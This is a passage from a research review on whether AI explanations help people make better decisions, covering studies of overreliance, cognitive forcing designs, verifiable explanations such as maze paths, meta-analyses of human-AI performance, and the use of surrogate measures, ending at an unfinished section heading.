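In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, but people mostly read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. For the main experiment, the researchers added a time limit and asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The experiment therefore measures whether people relied on the AI, not whether they reached the right verdict.

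### Persuasive reasons and visual puzzles

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people's decisions were correct. The 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

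The researchers preregistered a prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups (p = .44). With 80 people per group and 20 decisions each, the margin of error for comparing two groups is at least 3 percentage points, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction (p = .03). Much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, so following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect on reliance and slowed people down.

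About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when shown only its prediction, compared with 31% with neutral explanations and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. These differences were not significant. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with text from newer models and expect the newer models to give similar results, but they did not test this on people.

A better model does not guarantee a benefit either, because the task also matters. The team whose students did much better on LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's explanations had earlier tried similar support on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In the first puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after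 seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap.

A second puzzle experiment assigned 100 other students to different kinds of support. Students who saw Claude's explanations followed 84% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Students who saw a different model's probabilities for each option followed 76% and corrected 38%. Each group had only 20 students, and neither difference was statistically significant. All the groups with an AI had similar overall accuracy.

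The contrast may arise because an LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can check the argument against the question line by line. With a description of shapes and rotations, the reader has to turn the words back into a picture before checking them. The experiments also used different models and different people, so they can't show whether this was the cause.

### Prediction and decision for the same explanations

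The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, summarised by Marusich and colleagues, in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and tended to understand the model's reasoning much better on an objective test. Despite these results, the stories had no effect on whether users' own decisions agreed with the AI's. The comparison is only partial, because agreeing with an AI is not the same as being right.

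In their experiments, Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues, and Poché and colleagues did not have anyone make a decision with the explanations. The puzzle study and the studies by Kim and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Marusich and colleagues measured decisions or reliance, but did not test whether people could predict the model's answer to a changed question. Other researchers may have done both, but these seven papers do not show whether the model-written explanations that best help people predict a model also help them make decisions.

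Studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues both used American census records and asked a model to guess incomes. In the first study, explanations helped other models predict the model's guesses, averaged over all the study's tasks. In the second, explanations did not help people guess incomes more accurately. The models, explanations and readers were all different, so this is weak evidence that explanations can help predict a model without improving decisions, but it fits the apartment experiments, in which knowing a model's weights did not help people use it well.

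## Designs that reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice

In most of the experiments so far, explanations left people accepting about as many of the AI's mistakes as before, or more. Some designs have reduced that number by making people stop and think before they can follow the advice, or by making mistakes quick to spot. Both approaches have worked in controlled experiments, mostly with lay people and simulated AIs, but they did not always improve people's overall accuracy.

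### Making people ask, wait or decide first

A cognitive forcing function is an extra step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and pushes a person to reason. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice because they suspected, as in the food study, that people skim explanations to save effort.

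The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk and saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from about ten options each. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained few carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that one was missing.

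Two designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were forcing designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they answered alone and could then revise their answer. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each design had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong on three.

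| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
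| Found the system complex, 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

With forcing, people accepted a quarter fewer of the AI's wrong choices (p = .003) and found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI.

Accuracy over all meals did not improve, because forcing also made people reject good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored meals, so the averages imply that people found the main source about 72% of the time when the AI was right and the advice appeared immediately, but only about 67% of the time with forcing. The net effect is

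0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 point

If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy.

Overreliance may have dropped without people studying the explanations more closely. Someone who never clicks the button to see the AI's advice cannot copy its mistakes, and someone who answers before seeing the advice may stick to that answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and did not report how often people opened the advice.

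### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

The researchers split participants into halves by need for cognition, a personality trait measured by questionnaire. It describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong choices from 77% to 57% (p = .004). In the other half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

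Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already do better at such tasks, and might widen the gap between them and other people. The evidence is mixed. Acceptance fell by about a quarter both in the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more and in the other half. The result was significant in only one group, but that doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the main source of carbohydrates much more often with forcing. The half who enjoyed thinking more found it 29% of the time with forcing and 8% without, and the other half 26% and 9%. The groups differed more clearly on the complete decision, including the replacement. On those meals, the half who enjoyed thinking more went from 2% to 11% correct, while the other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

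According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages in the table support this only weakly. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were small and not significant. The claim is based mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations could appear even if every design were equally popular, since a trusting person will accept more advice of any quality.

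The best evidence for a conflict between ratings and performance comes from the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more. They gained most clearly from forcing, but their trust fell with it from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were significant, while the other half's ratings did not fall significantly.

Later summaries can overstate this trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome, but the 2021 questionnaire covered only trust, preference, difficulty and complexity.

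### Mazes and the cost of checking

Forcing makes following the AI take more effort. Designers can instead make the AI easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept wrong advice are often choosing to, even if not consciously. They can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only when the benefit is worth the extra work.

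A simple version of this account treats checking as worthwhile when

(1 − p) × V > C

where p is the chance that the AI is right, V is the value of a correct answer and C is the effort of checking, assuming that a check always leads to the correct answer. An explanation can change people's behaviour by lowering C. It will do little if reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem, which Vasconcelos and colleagues believe was true of the food and LSAT experiments.

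Five experiments tested the account with 731 people from Prolific, another website for paid online studies. People had to find which one of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

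In the table, a positive number means that people accepted fewer wrong answers with the design named second. If the interval includes zero, the difference may be due to chance.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, then drawn path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer only, then drawn path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer only, then drawn path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
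| The same in a later experiment with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Path in words, then drawn path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Path in words, then drawn path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, then 50 cents, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates look like differences in log-odds; they are not percentages. One comparison includes a group that accepted no wrong answers, and its estimate is above 40, which is typical of a logistic model when a group is at 0%. If so, the drawn path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a hard maze to about a sixth. Someone who would have accepted half of the wrong answers without the path would accept about 15% with it.

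The results mostly fit the account. The drawn path made a large difference in hard mazes but no detectable difference in easy ones, which people can solve almost at a glance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, but the estimate was positive but too uncertain to confirm it. In hard mazes, the path also raised overall accuracy, which forcing had not done, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

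A path written out as "left, up, right" contains the same information as a drawn one, but people have to trace it square by square. People given the written path accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. The researchers recruited the written-path group after the first experiment and compared it with people who had already taken part, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The later experiment with bonuses used new participants for both groups and confirmed that the drawn path helped in hard mazes.

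The same experiment varied the bonus for a correct answer. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a perfect check is worth an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the high bonus and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents at the low one. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was high, as the account predicts. A study that pays a flat fee may therefore find more overreliance than one that pays for accuracy.

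In another experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong, but it is less useful as a design because software that could detect the illegal step could also tell, without a person's help, that the AI's route had failed.

The final experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower payment changed after each choice until it was close to the amount at which they had no preference. People gave up 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a drawn path than for a written one, and 17 more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one.

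Here, people preferred the explanation that protected them better from wrong advice, unlike the people who enjoyed thinking in the meal experiment. This is probably because people like whatever saves them effort. The drawn path saved effort and exposed mistakes, while the forcing designs protected people by giving them more to do. If this is right, people will prefer the better design only when it is also the easier one.

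Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that mazes are low-stakes, that some participants enjoyed them, and that the AI's explanations were perfect. The path drawn to explain an answer always went through a wall when the AI was wrong and never when it was right. Few real explanations distinguish right answers from wrong ones this reliably.

### Why a drawn path settles the answer and a feature chart does not

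*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The explanation does not have to show how the AI reached that answer.

Suppose the question is whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Finding one may mean trying many dead ends, but checking a drawn route only requires following it and looking for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which have no known fast general method of finding a solution, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. A drawn route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is yes, but if it crosses a wall, the maze may still have another route.

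A small change to the question can remove the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the question is which has the shortest route, showing a path to the AI's chosen exit gives people no information about the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Even then, unless each exit has only one route, people would have to trust that each path is the shortest or search the maze themselves.

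A feature-attribution chart like the ones the fraud analysts saw might show that a new account and a distant delivery address raised the risk score. An analyst can confirm both facts and still not know whether the buyer stole the card, since many honest customers send presents to distant addresses. The chart shows what influenced the model, but the analyst needs to know whether the purchase is fraudulent.

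Two explanations can have the same format but differ in whether people can use them to check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two that both highlight text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to check an answer about his birthplace. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to check whether a review is positive, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

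An accurate explanation of the model may therefore not help with the decision, as with the apartment model's visible weights. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation could misrepresent how the AI reached its answer and still help with a single decision, if it let the person confirm that answer.

They acknowledge that an explanation may also help by exposing a serious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare. The AI may make a mistake for a plausible reason, which leaves no flaw to see. It may also give a right answer for a bad reason, so the person may wrongly reject it, and has to solve the problem from scratch either way. The heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs were close to a direct test of this, and they did not significantly help clinicians who got biased advice.

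Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. People achieved complementary performance in all five results where it did, which included the mazes and a quiz game. They achieved it in three of the 24 where it did not, and in those three they also achieved it with only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were public. Some of those judgements are debatable. For example, they counted written reasons as verifiable for quiz questions but not for LSAT questions, even though a reader can also check an LSAT argument against the text. A stronger test would have people who did not know the results make these judgements. Later evidence has mostly supported the theory. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources reduced acceptance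 of a chatbot's wrong answers, but explanations did not.

Verifiability is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawn path covering 90% of the route might save enough effort to help. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but by less than complete solutions did.

### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

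Fok and Weld also question the usual measure of overreliance, which is based on whether the advice a person followed turned out to be right. They call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person followed whoever was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. For example, when unsure, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

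A low rate of overreliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 possible labels for a picture and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations are so clear that people always know when it is right. People would never follow its wrong advice, but someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

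In the meal experiment, people alone found the main source of carbohydrates in 42% of the meals, people with forcing in 57%, and the AI in 75%. Copying the AI every time would have given more correct answers than forcing did, even though it would have meant accepting every wrong suggestion, the worst possible score for overreliance. Forcing is easier to justify when people can recognise mistakes, or when following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than missing a right one.

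### Explaining why the AI disagrees with the user

Most explanations give the reasons for the AI's answer without addressing what the user was thinking. A contrastive explanation says why one answer is better than one the user might have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether such explanations teach people to make better decisions without the AI.

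In one study, 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for instance, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates for her. A one-sided explanation listed the points in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation told participants that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility. A model trained on other people's answers predicted which exercise people would likely choose, and GPT-4 wrote the text of the explanations.

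Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and five more alone. One group gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the explanation then compared the two.

| | No AI | One-sided explanation | Contrast with a likely answer | Contrast with the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during the 14 tasks | 31% | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 58% | 58% | 59% |
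| Correct afterwards, without AI | 32% | 39% | 47% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely answer scored 8 percentage points higher afterwards than people who saw one-sided explanations, or 0.4 more correct answers out of five (p = .02). The test came immediately after the practice, so it is unknown whether the skill would last. An experiment that measured only accuracy with the AI would have missed this benefit.

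The explanations did not reduce overreliance. One reason may be that when the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake people were most likely to make and contrasted it with another wrong answer. This made the AI's mistake look like the better option. The researchers suggest the result might change if the alternative were better than the AI's recommendation.

Answering first did not help people reject wrong advice either, although it was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues suspect that an explanation of why the AI's answer is better than the person's own is especially persuasive, which might cancel the benefit of answering first. They could not test this because they had no group that answered first and then saw a one-sided explanation.

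Forcing also failed in a more serious setting, judgements of psychiatric violence risk. *AI Watchdog* summarises an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations. The failure was especially clear among people low in need for cognition, which is consistent with the concern that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos raised in 2021.

People who answered first in the exercise study felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw the contrast with a likely answer. Forcing can lower ratings in this way, and here it did not lead people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Across all the groups with an AI, people who felt more connected to it were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also accepted more of its mistakes (0.22), as one would expect if they followed it more often. The measure of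 connection included trust. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

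## Pooled results across hundreds of experiments

Most experiments on explanations had too few participants to detect a gain of a few points, and their results often disagree. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the precise ones, so it can find effects that single experiments miss.

Experiments score people in different ways, so researchers first convert each result to a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Hedges' g corrects this measure for small samples, which otherwise make the gap look too large. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

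### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons.

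On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), a result called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementary performance.

| | Comparisons | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
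| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI gave explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Choosing among options or giving a number | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

When people are better than the AI, the two comparisons in the table are identical. Their figures, 0.40 and 0.46, differ only because of how the statistical models were fitted, and both are 0.39 when these 121 results are analysed separately.

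The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can match the better of the two by ignoring it, but someone who is worse can do so reliably only by copying the AI every time, which participants rarely do.

The overall average therefore depends on which pairings researchers studied. Weighting −0.54 and 0.46 by the number of comparisons gives −0.21, close to the published −0.23. With equal numbers of each kind of pairing, the average would have been about −0.04. The average describes the experiments well but poorly predicts what would happen in a hospital whose doctors are better than its AI.

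The results also varied widely. I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain, was 97.7% for complementary performance and 93.8% for augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects on complementary performance at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly 42% are above zero. Similarly, people with the AI did better than either alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons (44%) that involved decisions scored by accuracy, though some of those will have been luck.

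### Explained advice against plain advice

Explanations made no significant difference to either outcome in the 2024 meta-analysis, nor did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to the relative ability of people and AI, the type of task and the division of labour.

That advice may be premature, because the result comes largely from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could hide a benefit. A better test compares AI advice with and without explanations in the same experiment.

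*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons with 999 observations. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations in favour of explanations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30, p = .53). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, that interval would run from a 1.5-point drop to a 3-point gain.

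Schemmer and colleagues also compared people who received advice with an explanation to people who received no help. The difference was much larger, at 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), but most of it probably came from the advice itself.

The pooled 0.07 is based on mixed evidence. The largest gain came from the small diabetes study by van der Waa and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, and two of the 11 comparisons appear to have tested only that. Bansal and colleagues' much larger experiment was not included in this average because it had no group with plain advice. It would have been one of the most informative experiments to include, with its confidence baseline used in place of plain advice.

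*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a larger meta-analysis of 27 articles, reached a similar conclusion. Its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations included 7,706 participants. Adding explanations improved performance slightly, and studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (feature attribution, examples, or changes to the input that would alter the AI's answer) made no significant difference by itself. This fits the conflicting results on whether examples or rules protect people better from an AI's errors.

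### Whether people find out if they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that one reason explanations so rarely helped is that most experiments never told participants the correct answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI's reasons were good. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions with this feedback.

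Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had AI explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). People who had both explanations and feedback tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

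The idea is plausible, and the fraud analysts, who got no feedback during their experiment, asked for something similar. But none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other features of the experiments could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational for this reason.

A few experiments could also account for much of the result. Bansal and colleagues' experiment gave participants feedback and had 11 conditions with explanations. Those conditions could make up nearly half of the 24 comparisons, yet participants did just as well without explanations. The reanalysis includes 172 comparisons with explanations and the original includes 142, although both use the same 370 comparisons.

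### Generative AI, reviewed by AI agents

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same team released *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and is designed to update itself as new papers appear. AI agents do nearly all the work. For the first release, they screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read the papers that passed, and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 of them.

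Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The pattern matches the 2024 result, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

The second average is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. Eight of the 54 were outliers, and removing them reduced the shortfall to −0.20, which was still significant (p = .004).

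The 0.53 may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they find a benefit. The 2024 data showed the same pattern. In 2026, a standard method for filling in missing studies found none to add, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this does not settle the matter.

In the 2024 data, the average difference from the better of the two rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues thought this might show that researchers were designing better experiments. The newer result casts doubt on that progress. If experiments did improve, the improvement has not carried over to generative AI.

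### A link between explanations and augmentation

In *AutoAnalysis*, AI help improved people's performance, compared with working alone, more when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). The 2024 meta-analysis found no such link. One possible reason for the difference is that a language model's explanation, unlike a feature attribution, can contain facts and arguments the reader lacks.

In their discussion of the results, Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a link between explanations and complementary performance. They do report that dividing the work between people and AI, for instance by giving them different subtasks, was associated with more augmentation (p = .005) and better performance relative to the better of the two working alone (p = .031).

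Explanations could go with more augmentation and still not help people outperform the AI. If the AI is better than people, then

gain over people alone = AI's lead over people − shortfall behind the AI

Experiments in which the AI has a bigger lead will tend to show more augmentation, whatever the AI displays. Suppose that researchers happened to test explanations with stronger AI systems or on tasks that people find harder:

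| Made-up experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people | Shortfall behind AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 70% | 76% | 74% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Explained advice | 55% | 85% | 75% | 20 points | 10 points |

A meta-analysis of these two experiments would link explanations to five times as much augmentation and a larger shortfall, even if the explanations changed no answers.

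Explanations may also have a real benefit. If they make people follow a stronger AI more often, people would improve more over working alone but still perform worse than the AI. Their shortfall against the AI would shrink by as many points as their gain grew, but an analysis of 171 comparisons could easily miss this. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, and the characteristics overlap, so these possibilities can't be told apart from the data. They describe these analyses as exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

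They also did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. With enough tests, some will look significant by chance. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value for the link between explanations and augmentation would stay below .05 with up to 24 tests, but the one for the link between divided work and complementary performance would not stay below .05 with even two.

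The agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A separate agent, built on a model from a different company, rechecked another 30 and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but even with no errors in 30 papers, the true share of papers with an error could be as high as about 10%. The published results of that check also don't cover whether the agents correctly recorded which experiments used explanations, which the p-value of .002 depends on.

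### When people and an AI can beat the better of the two

The averages show that complementary performance is hard to achieve, but they don't explain why it happens in some experiments and not in others. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study this mathematically by analyzing rules that combine a person's answer with an AI's answer based on how confident each is. Such a rule can do better than the stronger of the two only if their errors overlap little enough and their confidence helps show which one is right.

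The result depends on the cases in which only one of the two is right. Let a be the share of cases that only the AI gets right and b the share that only the person gets right. If the AI is better overall, the rule must pick the right answer in more than

a/(a + b)

of these cases. Always choosing the AI's answer would achieve exactly this share.

| | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Must pick correctly more than |
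|---|---|---|---|
| Both 75% accurate, unrelated errors | 18.75% | 18.75% | 50% |
| AI 80%, person 60%, unrelated errors | 32% | 12% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini and lay people | 27.9% | 8.9% | 76% |

The last row uses Xu and colleagues' results. When only the person or only GPT-5-mini was right, it was GPT-5-mini about three times out of four. A person who recognised the right answer in 70% of those cases would be doing well, but the combined result would still be worse than the AI's alone.

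When two people's errors overlap, there are fewer cases where one is right and the other is wrong. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are both 75% accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, exactly one of them is right in 22.5% of cases. If they trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb, the correlation might be 0.8, which would lower the figure to 7.5%. Guo and colleagues add that when errors overlap heavily, disagreements tend to occur where neither person is sure, so confidence is little help in choosing whose answer to use.

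Guo and colleagues' exact formulas should be treated with caution. They put the highest workable correlation at roughly the accuracy of the two members, but this holds only when both are close to guessing. For two members who are 75% accurate, their fuller formula gives a limit of 2.25, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Another formula implies that these two members could gain 12.5 points even if their confidence carried no information, but in that case they could do no better than 75%. Guo and colleagues also cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the claim that people and AI achieve complementary performance in only 30% of cases, but its count for decisions scored by accuracy is 44%.

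The general conditions are sound, though, and some systems meet them without explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis describes an experiment in which an AI learned to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. It classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and left the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

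The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. People often knew the correct diagnosis when AI models failed. Adding a single model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy, and combinations of several people and several models were the most reliable.

Guo and colleagues' limits apply only to combining answers that people and an AI have already reached, so they do not rule out larger gains from discussion that leads to a new answer. The limits also do not account for any information in an explanation beyond the AI's confidence. For example, a path drawn through a maze can show that the AI's answer is wrong even when the AI is certain and the person has no answer yet.

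## When a simplified test can stand in for the real decision

Drug researchers face much the same problem as researchers who test AI explanations. To learn whether a cancer drug lengthens lives, they must follow many patients for a long time, so they often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Statisticians have studied for decades when a surrogate can safely replace the outcome of interest, and their condition also applies to forward simulation and ratings.

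### The condition for a surrogate

The statistician Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the true outcome, in 1989. *Informed decision-making*, a paper on evaluating surrogates, explains that a measure qualifies under his definition if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires the measure to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

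For explanations, let Z be the design a person sees, S their score on the simplified test, and T whether they decide correctly. The requirement, in simplified form, is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a simplified test to stand in for the real decision, test scores must predict how well people decide. Among people with the same score, knowing which explanation they saw should not improve that prediction. The explanation designs must also affect scores in a way that changes average decision quality.

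In a made-up example, people who pass a prediction test decide correctly 80% of the time, and people who fail it 60%. Design A gets 70% of people to pass, and design B gets 40%. If the designs differ in no other way, their users' accuracy is

A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

B: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

The test picks the right design. Now suppose B also makes the AI's mistakes easy to see, which adds 8 points to the accuracy of everyone who uses it. B is then the better design, at 76%, but A still wins the test, and people who pass still decide better than people who fail. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that it can arise even when a measure meets Prentice's criteria. A participant's carefulness, for example, can raise both test scores and decision accuracy,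 so a correlation between the two doesn't show that raising test scores would improve decisions.

Forward simulation has failed the condition in both directions. In the apartment experiments, a visible formula greatly improved people's predictions of the model but not their use of it. In the food study, people predicted the AI about equally well with both styles of explanation, but rejected 15 points more of its wrong advice with one style than with the other. The food result is weaker evidence because its prediction task was hard enough to hide a difference.

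An explanation that raises trust will probably make people follow the AI more often, which can improve or worsen their decisions depending on how accurate the AI is. A trust rating might therefore be a fair surrogate for how often people follow advice, but not for how well they decide unless the AI's accuracy is also known.

Prentice's condition is strict, and Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests it may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify. A simplified test can choose correctly between two designs without capturing the whole effect, as long as the part it misses is smaller than the part it captures. In the example, design A remains the right choice until B's hidden advantage exceeds 6 points.

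### How many designs it takes to check a test

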